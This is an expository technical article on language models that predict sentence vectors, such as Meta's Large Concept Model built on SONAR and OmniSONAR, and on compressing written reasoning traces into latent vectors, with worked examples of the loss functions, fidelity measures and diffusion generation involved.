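# Language models that predict sentence or concept vectors, and the compression of reasoning traces

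## Tokens, vectors and written reasoning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Almost all large language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and produce one token at a time. When such a model solves a problem in several steps, it usually writes out the steps before the answer, also one token at a time. Two lines of research take different approaches. In one, the model predicts a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that represents a whole sentence or a group of tokens, and another network turns the vector into words. In the other, an ordinary token-level model still reads the question and writes the answer, but it reasons in fewer, denser steps, many of which are not words.

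### How a token-level model works

A tokenizer first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Most common English words are a single token and rare words fall into several pieces. For any sequence of tokens, the model then computes a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score *u* and divides by the total:

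p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks either the most probable word or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

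Training uses the same probabilities. The training text supplies the right next token, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. In the toy case, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the true next word is "all", and about 2.5 if it is "that". Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

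The softmax sums over a complete list of candidates, which is easy with 100,000 tokens. But nobody can list all possible sentences, and this causes much of the technical difficulty in predicting them.

Nearly all current language models use a type of network called a transformer to compute scores for the next token from the tokens so far. The transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or so. At each layer, every position has a vector called its hidden state, and a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the hidden states at earlier positions. The model computes the scores for the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. So even a token-level model computes in vectors, and uses tokens only for its input and output.

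### What a written trace does

Suppose someone has 3 boxes of 12 pens each and gives away 7 pens. A model asked how many remain might write the reasoning trace "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29." and then answer 29.

To answer 29 at once, the network would have to multiply and subtract within a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The trace splits the work, so the pass that produces "36" only has to multiply, and the pass that produces "29" can start from "36" as input. Only the chosen token is fed from the top layer back to the bottom, and choosing it discards whatever else the final hidden state held, including how close the runners-up were. However, later positions can also draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, layer by layer, and those may hold information that never appears in the text.

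The pens trace has 12 tokens, six in each of its two sentences, if each number, sign and full stop counts as one token (real tokenizers differ over details such as spaces). A latent token is a vector that takes a position in the model's sequence but isn't a word from its vocabulary. Two latent tokens could replace the whole trace.

| Unit | What the model produces | Steps | Original tokens per step |
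|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3, ×, 12, =, 36, full stop, 36, −, 7, =, 29, full stop | 12 | 1 |
| Sentence vector | One vector for "3 × 12 = 36." and one for "36 − 7 = 29." | 2 | 6 |
| Latent token | Two vectors with no fixed wording | 2 | 6 |

The compression factor is the number of original tokens that one vector replaces, here 6 for both kinds of vector. A sentence vector comes with a decoder, a network trained to turn such vectors back into sentences, but a latent token may have none, and nothing guarantees that the first of the two latent tokens holds 36 and the second 29. The compression factor also leaves out some computation, because the decoder still has to write out a sentence vector's six tokens if anyone is to read it.

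### Why researchers want larger steps

A model that predicts larger units throughout would represent the pens question as a few sentence vectors and the answer as another, while a method that compresses only the reasoning trace leaves the question and answer as tokens. The two approaches have overlapping but different motives.

Both families are meant to shorten sequences. Attention compares each position with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) calculated the reduction for *INSET*, a system that fills in a missing sentence. For a document of N_s sentences with N_t tokens each, the computation falls from N_s²N_t² to N_s² + N_sN_t², ignoring constants. The N_sN_t² term covers processing the tokens inside each sentence. For 50 sentences of 20 tokens, the total drops from 1,000,000 to 22,500. For the pens trace, it drops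 only from 144 to 76, so the reduction depends heavily on document length.

Meta's Large Concept Model, which predicts the next sentence vector, has broader aims. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) expect sequences at least ten times shorter than a token-level model's, assuming that a sentence averages 10 to 20 tokens. They also want reasoning that does not depend on any one language. Their model works in SONAR, an existing space of sentence vectors that covers 200 languages in text, so the same predicted vectors can be decoded into English or another language without repeating the reasoning. Finally, they want the model to plan above the level of the word. Their example is a researcher who gives the same fifteen-minute talk several times, with different words and perhaps in different languages, but with the same flow of ideas. Barrault and colleagues grant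 that token-level models may learn such a hierarchy implicitly. They "stipulate" that an explicit hierarchy produces more coherent long texts, a claim that needs experiments to back it up.

The main argument for compressing only the trace is that written reasoning wastes computation. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Latent Space*, a survey of models that compute in vectors, that a chain of thought for a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, most of which keep the prose grammatical and connected but add little substance. Each token requires a full pass through the network and a probability calculation over the whole vocabulary, and the passes must happen one after another. Reducing the hidden state to a single word at every step may also lose detail. Yu and colleagues accept, as a trade-off, that people cannot read the resulting vectors directly.

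The argument from redundancy has a gap, because a token that adds nothing for the reader still gives the network another pass through its layers. In the pens trace, the equals sign carries very little information, but the model does some computation at that position, which may or may not be useful. Deleting the words also deletes those passes. Experiments are needed to find out how many passes a model can do without, and the number probably differs between a two-step sum and a long proof.

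### Decodable, accurate, faithful

Whether anyone can "read" a compressed step is really three questions, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The weakest requirement is that the step be decodable, meaning that some method, called a readout, turns the vector into text. If a readout of the first latent token in the pens problem gives "3 × 12 = 36," the step is decodable. It would also be decodable if the readout gave "The pens are blue," because decodability doesn't depend on what the text says.

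A text readout of a vector is accurate if it matches what the vector holds. When an encoder (the network that turns text into a vector) has made the vector from a known sentence, accuracy can be checked by decoding the vector and comparing the result with the original. Barrault and colleagues ran this check on their training documents. Accuracy is much harder to establish for a vector that the model produced itself, because there is no original to compare with. An accurate readout also reproduces the network's mistakes, so if the network has worked out 3 × 12 as 35, the readout gives 35.

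A decoded text is faithful if it reports the information that the model used to reach its answer. This is the most demanding of the three. A latent token might hold 36 and decode accurately to 36, yet play no part in the answer, because the question's tokens remain available and the network could work out the result from them another way. One way to test this is to replace the vector for 36 with a vector for 40 and see whether the answer moves from 29 to 33. If it stays at 29, the answer did not depend on that step.

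An ordinary written trace automatically passes the tests of decodability and accuracy, because each step is its text. It can still fail the test of faithfulness, since a model can write "3 × 12 = 36" and arrive at 29 in some other way. It would therefore be a mistake to measure compressed reasoning against perfect transparency, which written reasoning does not achieve either. Compression certainly does remove the guarantee of decodability and accuracy.

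### What the experimenters hold equal

A claim that one design beats another depends on what the two models have in common. Parameter-matched models have the same number of adjustable weights, data-matched models learn from the same training text, and compute-matched models use the same amount of arithmetic. For compute-matched models, one also has to specify whether that arithmetic is done during training or while answering.

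Two models can match in parameters and data but differ in how much computation they do. Suppose a token-level model and a sentence-level model each have a billion parameters and run over the same document of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences. The token-level model makes 1,000 predictions and the sentence-level model makes 50, so the token-level model's main network does roughly twenty times as much arithmetic. If the token-level model performs better, the extra arithmetic may be the reason. If the sentence-level model performs better, the count of a billion may have left out its encoder and decoder, which have parameters of their own and often a long training history. Barrault and colleagues report better results in many languages than existing models "of the same size", but those models are matched only in parameters.

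For compressed traces, the most important comparison is usually at answering time. Generating two latent tokens nearly always takes less compute than generating twelve written ones. A harder test is to compare the model that uses compressed traces with a token-level model that has a similar compute budget, writes a terse trace or none at all, and has had the same training on the same kind of problem.

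### Precursors before December 2024

INSET, one of several predecessors of the Large Concept Model, already had the same three-part structure. Its encoder was built from BERT, a Google network that represents text as vectors, and its decoder from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between them was a transformer that worked only on sentence vectors. Given seven consecutive sentences from a hotel review or a recipe with the middle one missing, the transformer predicted a vector for the missing sentence, and the decoder turned that vector into text. Huang and colleagues trained the transformer to make the predicted vector point in the same direction as the true one. They found that if they trained the encoder and decoder for too long, reconstruction kept improving, but the pair began to memorize individual tokens, and sentences with similar meanings no longer had nearby vectors. They therefore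 stopped that training early.

Ippolito, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models*, made up for the missing list of sentences by supplying one. Their model took BERT vectors for the first four sentences of a short story and ran a softmax over some 96,000 candidate fifth sentences, just as a token-level model does over its vocabulary. With only about 6 million trainable parameters, it picked the sensible one of two endings 73.0% of the time on a 2016 test set, where guessing gives 50%. A version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, further trained on the same stories, scored 59.9%, while systems that learned from labelled endings were already above 90%. When the sentence-level model had to find the true ending among about 98,000, it ranked that ending in the top ten only 10.3% of the time. For a story about a shivering girl named Becky, its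 first choice was an ending about a shivering Laura, and a story about fishing got an ending about golf. The names and the sports were probably too close together in the vector space. The same weakness would lead to a wrong answer in the pens problem if the vectors for 36 and 35 were that close.

*SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, August 2024) applied the idea to OPT, a family of openly available general-purpose language models. It replaced the layer that reads tokens with a small sentence encoder and put a sentence decoder at the other end. Its "sentences" were often only clauses, because it also split the text at commas. Larger vectors made it possible to reconstruct a sentence more accurately from a single vector. Perplexity, for which 1 would be perfect, was 3.6 for the weakest version, with 768 numbers per vector, and 1.1 for the strongest, with 2,048. On OPT models with 125 million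 to 1.3 billion parameters, the paper reported inference 204% to 365% faster, 86% to 91% less memory for the same length of context, and perplexity at 46% to 75% of its original value. The speed and memory gains are expected from shorter sequences, but the perplexity gain is harder to interpret. The sentence-level versions were trained on about 5.6 billion tokens from the same web collection as the test paragraphs, and an OPT model without that training would start at a disadvantage.

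*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) made a more general argument, from outside language modelling, that machines should predict representations of what comes next instead of the raw data. In its Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, one encoder turns the present observation *x* into a vector and another does the same for the future observation *y*. A predictor then estimates the second vector from the first, and the error is the distance between the estimate and the true vector. The encoder can drop irrelevant or unpredictable details, so the predictor does not have to account for them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. An extra variable can represent the remaining uncertainty, such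 as whether a car will turn left or right at a fork.

This approach suits text less well than video. A single digit is a small part of a sentence, but changing one in "36 − 7 = 29" makes the equation false. LeCun also acknowledged that a JEPA cannot easily generate *y* itself, whereas a language model must eventually produce words. Barrault and colleagues note that the Large Concept Model is similar to JEPA, with the main difference that JEPA emphasizes learning a good representation space, while the Large Concept Model tries to predict accurately within an existing one. Its results therefore depend on how much of a sentence survives encoding into that space and decoding back into text.

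## Turning a sentence into a vector and back

The Large Concept Model works in the vector space of SONAR, a modified translation system. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built SONAR from NLLB, a Meta model that translates between 200 languages. They kept NLLB's encoder and decoder but reduced the connection between them to a single vector of 1,024 numbers for each sentence.

### The path through SONAR

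Take the sentence "36 − 7 = 29." from the pens problem. The tokenizer cuts it into tokens, say six of them. The encoder, a transformer with 24 layers, turns these into six hidden states of 1,024 numbers each. Every hidden state has already mixed in information from the rest of the sentence, including the order of the words. Pooling then averages the hidden states:

z = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

Each number in z is the mean of the six numbers at the same position in the encoder's hidden states. The decoder, which also has 24 layers, generates the output one token at a time in whichever of the 200 languages the user chooses. It predicts each token from z and the tokens before it. NLLB's decoder can also attend to each of the encoder's hidden states, and so to the particular word it is translating. SONAR's decoder cannot, so it may get details wrong if the averaging lost them.

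The usual measure of the loss is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a text and a reference text. It takes the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, computes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the text is too short:

BLEU = 100 × (length penalty) × (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^(1/4)

To compute auto-encoding BLEU, the experimenter encodes a sentence, decodes the vector into the same language and scores the result using the original sentence as the reference.

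### Three training signals

SONAR's training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = L_translation + 0.1 · L_squared error + 0.01 · L_denoising

The translation term is the cross-entropy loss on the words of a correct translation. If a French sentence and a Swahili sentence mean the same thing, the decoder must produce the same English from both, which is easiest when their vectors are close. The two sentences share a meaning but hardly any words, so the vector comes to represent mainly the meaning. This isn't guaranteed, because a deep decoder can learn to produce the same sentence from two distant vectors.

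The squared-error term therefore pulls translations together directly, by penalizing the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation at the bottleneck between encoder and decoder. If this were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every sentence the same vector, which would be useless. The other two terms prevent this because the decoder needs different vectors to write different sentences.

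For the denoising term, the encoder receives a damaged copy of a sentence and the decoder has to restore the original. This trains the encoder to keep detail in the vector. Duquenne and colleagues gave the term a very small weight, and the scores below show why by comparing results as the training signals are varied. The scores are averages over 200 languages. The last column comes from a search test that takes a foreign sentence and retrieves the English sentence with the nearest vector. The search pool also contains decoys, which are copies of the true translation with a number, a name or a causal relation changed.

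| Training signals | Auto-encoding BLEU | BLEU into English | Search error with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and squared error | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| All three (SONAR) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
| SONAR, decoder trained further | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

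The bottleneck reduces translation quality surprisingly little. For comparison, NLLB, which has full access to the source, scores 35.2 into English. As the row for plain copying shows, when the model was also trained to reproduce undamaged sentences, it did so almost perfectly, so a single vector of this size can hold nearly all the wording of a typical sentence. But the vectors of different languages moved further apart, and both translation into English and search became much worse. Duquenne and colleagues chose a space that keeps less of the wording but aligns the languages better.

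In one of their examples, SONAR returned a long sentence about a Canadian professor of medicine with his name, university, city and association intact, but replaced "cautioned" with "warned", "chair" with "chairman" and "early days" with "early stages". These changes do no harm in a news report, but the symbols in an equation don't have synonyms, so replacing one would usually change the meaning.

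Auto-encoding BLEU always scores the vector and the decoder together, but the last row of the table shows the effect of changing only the decoder. Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder, picked random points on the line between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector, and trained the decoder to produce the translation from those points. Auto-encoding BLEU rose by 9.3 points although the vectors had not changed, so part of the apparent loss had come from the decoder. A decoder that is a strong language model can also make a vector seem to contain more than it does, by filling in missing words.

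### Where to cut, and how long a sentence may be

A concept-level model needs text split into sentences, which is difficult for web text because it has headings, lists, formulas and missing full stops. Barrault and colleagues compared the rule-based splitter in SpaCy, a language-processing library, with Segment any Text, a trained model that estimates the probability of a sentence boundary at each token. They ran both on 10,000 documents, or about 500,000 sentences, and computed auto-encoding BLEU for the resulting segments.

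Both tools did worse without a limit on sentence length, especially on sentences of more than 250 characters. With a cap of 200 characters, Segment any Text did slightly but consistently better than the other tool, and Barrault and colleagues used it to prepare their training data. When a sentence exceeds the cap, the program cuts it at the next most probable boundary.

The vector has 1,024 numbers regardless of the sentence's length. Each hidden state contributes a sixth of the average in a six-token sentence, but only a sixtieth in a sixty-token one. A longer sentence also gives the decoder more places to choose a near-synonym or drop a qualification. The problem is worst in scientific prose, where sentences are often long and complex. Capping the length improves reconstruction, but some "concepts" are then fragments of a sentence, with boundaries that depend on the splitting program.

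### Fragility

In English, SONAR reconstructs clean vectors fairly well. Barrault and colleagues report that the standard decoder has an auto-encoding BLEU of 79.5 on Flores, a translation benchmark, and 75.7 on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained a decoder further on vectors with random noise added, and it scored 88.0 on Flores and 87.5 on C4. This decoder was also trained on text from the Large Concept Model's training data, so the noise may not explain the whole gain. The 41.7 in the table above is an average over 200 languages, so it cannot be compared with these English scores.

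A decoder that changed roughly one word in every twenty-word sentence would average a BLEU score of about 88, since one wrong word near the middle of such a sentence lowers its score to about 86. Replacing "cautioned" with "warned" lowers the score as much as replacing 29 with 28.

Auto-encoding BLEU tests vectors that an encoder has made from real sentences. A model that predicts vectors will always miss by some distance, so it matters what the decoder writes from a point near the right one. Barrault and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call fragility. For a text fragment w with the vector x, they mix in noise, decode the result and compare the new text with the old:

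x′ = denormalize( √(1 − α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε )

fragility(w) = − average over α and ε of score( w, decode(x′) )

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of noise. At α = 0.1, the mixture is about 0.95 times the original vector plus 0.32 times the noise. The normalize step subtracts each coordinate's median and divides by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values), which puts all 1,024 coordinates on a similar scale. The score is either BLEU or the similarity of the two texts, measured with an encoder unrelated to SONAR. Because of the minus sign, a text that changes little when noise is added has low fragility.

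Barrault and colleagues applied this test to 50 million text fragments. Numbers, web links, references and identifiers such as serial codes were the most fragile. Short technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. SONAR's training data probably contained little such material, and much of it lacks context that a decoder could use to repair a damaged character.

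In arithmetic and code, the meaning depends on these parts. A small error in the vector for "The dog ran home" may change the decoded sentence to "The dog went home", which does little harm to a story. But if "36 − 7 = 29" decodes to "36 − 7 = 28", every later step that uses the result is wrong. In a program, one changed letter in a variable name can stop the code from running. The search test points to the same weakness without any added noise. SONAR's error rose from 1.4% with ordinary sentences in the pool to 15.2% with the decoys added, so a sentence with a changed number, name or cause quite often lies nearer to the foreign original than the true translation does.

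Random noise is a substitute for actual prediction error, which may be larger or smaller and may favour certain directions. A high fragility score suggests that numbers and identifiers are at risk, but it does not measure how often a particular model will get them wrong.

### How much text one vector can hold

The fragility of numbers might suggest that 1,024 values are too few. In principle they are plenty. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper bound on the number of tokens L that a vector can specify:

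L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

where d is the number of values in the vector, b the bits used to store each value and V the size of the vocabulary. A vector of 2,048 values at 16 bits each could specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. By the same formula, a vector of SONAR's size could specify about 965, far more than any sentence needs.

Kuratov and colleagues then looked for the practical limit without using an encoder. They froze an ordinary language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model predicted the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters and input vectors of 4,096 values, could predict 1,568 tokens of a book from a single vector. The smallest transformer they tried, with 160 million parameters, could predict 80 tokens.

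A text counted as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. A text at the limit could therefore still contain about 15 errors, and in free generation one error can lead to others. The language model can also predict many words of a novel without the vector. To separate the two contributions, Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with words drawn at random, which are almost impossible to predict. The limit fell to 792 tokens, but the vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave the same limit as the books, so memorized training text does not explain the result.

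These vectors would make poor targets for a model that predicts the next vector. When Kuratov and colleagues encoded the same 64-token passage repeatedly from different random starting points, they obtained vectors scattered across the space, often no more alike than the vectors of two different passages. They also decoded points on the straight line between two vectors that both reproduced the passage perfectly, and found errors along the line in every case they examined. A predictor trained on such vectors would have no single correct target, and the average of two correct vectors could easily be a wrong one. Finding one vector for a long text could also take 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre processor.

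Enough capacity to store a sentence in a vector thus doesn't guarantee that a model can predict that vector. Capacity requires only that some vector exists from which the decoder writes the right text. Prediction requires that similar contexts lead to nearby vectors, and that the points around a good vector decode to the same sentence or a harmless paraphrase. In SONAR's experiment with plain copying, the trained encoder allowed near-perfect reconstruction, but its vector space was badly organized.

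Trained encoders also pack text much less densely than Kuratov and colleagues' tuned vectors. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built models that replace every 4, 8 or 16 tokens with one vector, which the decoder reads in place of the text. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and a 4-billion-parameter decoder together on nearly 400 billion tokens, and the training included repeating compressed text word for word. The encoder reads up to 1,024 tokens at once, so each vector can draw on the text surrounding the tokens it replaces.

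At 16 tokens per vector, these vectors kept most of the information a chain of thought needs. Li and colleagues had the model write its solutions to mathematics problems in words and repeatedly compressed the older part of each solution, always leaving the question and at least the latest 256 tokens as text. The model solved 90.52% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, compared with 92.46% without compression. But at the same compression factor, even after training at this scale, the vectors did not fully replace the text when a task required exact recall. In tests that hide specific facts in a long document, the model did substantially better when it could retrieve the original text of a passage than when it had only the vectors.

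The MATH result is also weak evidence about how well a model can predict vectors, because the encoder made every vector from tokens that the model had already written. The model never had to choose a vector, so it could not make the kind of error that fragility is used to anticipate.

### OmniSONAR

Meta's successor to SONAR still uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it changes the geometry of the vector space more than its capacity. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) built both the encoder and the decoder from Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, instead of NLLB. They let the encoder attend in both directions, whereas a language model normally attends only to earlier tokens. Instead of averaging hidden states, they took the sentence vector from the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the sentence. They first trained the encoder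 and decoder on ordinary translation between 200 languages, before adding the single-vector bottleneck, because Llama officially supports only eight languages.

They also replaced the squared-error term with a contrastive loss, which pulls translations together and at the same time pushes other sentences away. For a sentence x, its translation y and a set of wrong candidates n, the loss is, apart from some refinements:

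L = − log [ exp(s(x, y)) / ( exp(s(x, y)) + Σ_n exp(s(x, n)) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors (how closely they point in the same direction) multiplied by a constant. This is the softmax of a token-level model with sentences in place of tokens. The missing list of all possible sentences does not matter here, as the other sentences in the training batch serve as the candidates.

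Most sentences in a batch are unrelated, so telling them apart teaches the encoder little about fine differences. Janeiro and colleagues therefore had a larger Llama model write five hard negatives for each sentence, which are near-copies with a different meaning. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these included "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and a version with 12 units.

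In short training runs, the contrastive loss alone gave an error of 16.2% on the search test with decoys. Adding the decoder's translation loss reduced the error to 9.0%, and adding hard negatives reduced it to 7.1%. With squared error in place of the contrastive loss, and no hard negatives, the error was 12.5%. The hard negatives closely resemble the test's decoys, so some of the last improvement may come from practice on that kind of question. Most of the total gain came earlier, from requiring the vector to be decodable.

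The finished model had a search error with decoys of 6.1% on the 200 Flores languages, compared with 15.3% for SONAR. Translation into English from a single vector improved from 52.9 to 55.4 on chrF++, which scores overlap in short character and word sequences from 0 to 100. A 3-billion-parameter version of NLLB with full access to the source text scored 55.8.

To go beyond 200 languages, Janeiro and colleagues froze the encoder as a teacher and trained a copy of it on 4,200 language varieties. They trained the copy to turn a sentence in a new language into a vector close to the teacher's vector for a translation of that sentence. On Bible passages in 1,560 languages, with no decoys added, the copy picked the wrong English counterpart 3.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for SONAR.

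Janeiro and colleagues included code and mathematics from the first stage of training, treating them as further languages alongside the original 200. Each training pair matches a line of code in one of seven programming languages, or a formula from a scientific paper, with an English description written by a language model. For instance, the formula Ψ ∈ L²(W) is paired with a sentence explaining that Ψ is a square-integrable function on the set W. Their model had an error rate of 16.6% at finding the equivalent of a code snippet in another programming language, compared with 26.9% for SONAR. This test measures matching by meaning, and the code results do not cover exact reproduction. A decoder trained to describe code in English can get the meaning right without being able to reproduce the line character by character.

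Janeiro and colleagues encoded 100 English how-to articles, averaging 6,725 characters, as one vector per sentence, and recovered the text with an auto-encoding BLEU of 99.71. That is roughly one wrong word in 860, or about one or two per article. They used a much larger decoder than the standard one, trained for this task, that read all of an article's vectors together. Because it could use neighbouring sentences to work out a doubtful word, the score is not directly comparable with the 88.0 for SONAR's noise-trained decoder on single sentences. Still, the result shows that very little of the wording of such articles is missing from the vectors.

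It is unclear whether OmniSONAR is less fragile than SONAR. The main experiments cover search, classification, translation and reconstruction, and none of them adds noise to a vector before decoding it. OmniSONAR may be less fragile, because Janeiro and colleagues describe SONAR's space as more collapsed, with vectors crowded together, and training with hard negatives pushes apart sentences that differ in a number or a negation. But moving the vectors for 28 and 29 further apart helps only if the decoder writes 29 from most of the points around the vector for 29, which also depends on the decoder's training. Spectrum, the language model that Janeiro and colleagues built on OmniSONAR, doesn't test this either, because it takes sentence vectors as input but writes its answers in tokens.

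## Predicting the next sentence vector: Meta's Large Concept Model

Unlike Spectrum, Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), published in December 2024, predicts the SONAR vector of a sentence that hasn't been written yet. Barrault and colleagues tried minimising squared error, diffusion and quantization. These methods differ mainly in how they handle texts that could continue in more than one way.

### The pipeline

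A program splits the input into sentences, and SONAR's encoder turns each one into a vector. A transformer reads these vectors in order and predicts the next one. The program adds the prediction to the sequence and runs the transformer again, as in token-by-token generation. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vectors into text. Barrault and colleagues trained only the transformer and kept the encoder and decoder frozen.

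Small layers at either end of the transformer convert SONAR vectors to its format and back. The input layer normalizes each vector as in the fragility test and maps its 1,024 numbers to the transformer's width of 2,048. The output layer reverses both steps.

The LCM's transformer continues from its predicted vectors, not from the decoded text. This saves work compared with SentenceVAE, which has to decode each predicted sentence and encode it again because its input and output vectors belong to different spaces. But it also means that if a predicted vector lies between the vectors of real sentences, the reader sees a clean sentence that doesn't fully match the vector the model continues from.

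A token-level model can end a text by choosing a special end token. The LCM has no list of tokens to choose from, so Barrault and colleagues added the sentence "End of text." to every training document. Generation stops when the cosine similarity between a new vector and the vector for that sentence exceeds 0.9. It also stops when a new vector has a similarity above 0.9 to the previous one, which usually means the model has begun to repeat itself. This second rule could end a text too early if two consecutive sentences differ only in a number.

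### Why squared error learns an average

The simplest version, called Base-LCM, is a standard 32-layer transformer. For each sentence in a document, its loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector x̂ and the true next vector x:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖²

This would work well if only one sentence could follow each context. Suppose instead that two sentences are equally likely to come next, and that each vector has only two numbers. "She took the train" has the vector (1, 0), and "She stayed at home" has the vector (−1, 0).

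| Prediction | Squared error if she took the train | Squared error if she stayed at home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards (0, 0), which is neither sentence. The same happens with any number of continuations. If m is the mean of the possible next vectors, then for any prediction p

average of ‖x − p‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − p‖²

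The model cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals m, so a larger model or more data only brings the prediction closer to the mean. The problem remains when the odds are unequal. If she takes the train 90% of the time, the best prediction is (0.8, 0), which is still not a sentence. A softmax over the two sentences would learn the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the program could then pick one of the sentences.

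The harm done by averaging depends on how different the candidates are. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) averaged the SONAR vectors of corresponding sentences in two short texts, one a more intense version of the other. The averages decoded to coherent sentences with an intermediate meaning. An average of near-paraphrases may therefore be quite usable, but there is no sensible midpoint between taking the train and staying at home. Most of the many possible continuations of a real context are not paraphrases of each other. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) rejects squared error for the same reason.

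### Generating a vector from noise

Image generators face the same problem, since many different pictures fit one caption, and they often solve it with diffusion. Barrault and colleagues adapted the method to sentence vectors. In training, they mix the true next vector x_0 with random noise:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where α_t² + σ_t² = 1

Here ε is the same kind of noise as in the fragility test, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). A noise schedule determines how fast α_t falls as t rises. With the default schedule, which follows a cosine curve, noise makes up about half of the mixture's variance at t = 0.5. The network μ receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the preceding sentence vectors c, and it learns to recover the clean vector:

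L = average over t and ε of ‖x_0 − μ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This is a squared error too, so one might expect the same averaging. At the highest noise level that is exactly what happens, because x_t then contains no information about x_0 and the best estimate in the toy case is again (0, 0). With less noise, x_t is evidence about which sentence it came from. If u is the first coordinate of x_t, the best estimate of the first coordinate of x_0 is

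tanh(α_t u / σ_t²)

where the tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For u = 0.5, the estimate is 0.61 when noise makes up half of the variance and more than 0.999 when it makes up a tenth. For u = −0.5, the signs are reversed.

To generate a sentence, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the clean vector, the program mixes that estimate with a little less noise than before, and the cycle repeats. If the vector happens to lean towards one sentence early on, each step strengthens that lean, so the process ends near (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Over many runs, each sentence comes up about half the time. Diffusion therefore produces one of the possible sentences, whereas a network trained to predict the vector directly with squared error would produce a blend of them.

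Barrault and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and generated with 40 steps. More steps tied the generated sentences more closely to the context, but with diminishing returns. The results were also sensitive to the scale of the initial noise. Scales of 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and larger ones usually produced longer sentences.

A further technique, called guidance, strengthens the influence of the context. During training, Barrault and colleagues hid the context from the network 15% of the time, so it learned to remove noise both with and without it. During generation, the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

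guided estimate = μ_without + γ (μ_with − μ_without)

At γ = 0 the context has no effect, and at γ = 1 it has its normal effect. The comparison below used γ = 3 for the two-tower model. At that setting, if a coordinate is 0.2 without the context and 0.5 with it, the guided value is 1.1, which is larger than both estimates. A rescaling step then partly corrects the size of the vector. Stronger guidance made the generated sentences depend more on the context, but it also made them repeat more of it and lie further from the true next sentence.

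Later developers have kept much of this method. *MIMIR* (Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile, 2026) presents a multilingual concept model. The sample program in mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B* runs Meta's code with the same 40 steps and stopping thresholds, but with γ = 1.5.

### One tower or two

The one-tower design uses one 32-layer transformer both to read the context and to remove the noise. In training, the input contains a clean and a noisy copy of every sentence in the document. An attention mask lets each position draw only on the clean copies of earlier sentences, so one pass trains the network on every sentence in the document.

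The two-tower design uses two transformers. A 5-layer contextualizer reads the preceding sentences, and a 13-layer denoiser cleans up the noisy vector while attending to the contextualizer's output. The noise level adjusts the scale and shift of the values inside each denoiser layer, so the same layers can make large corrections early on and small ones at the end.

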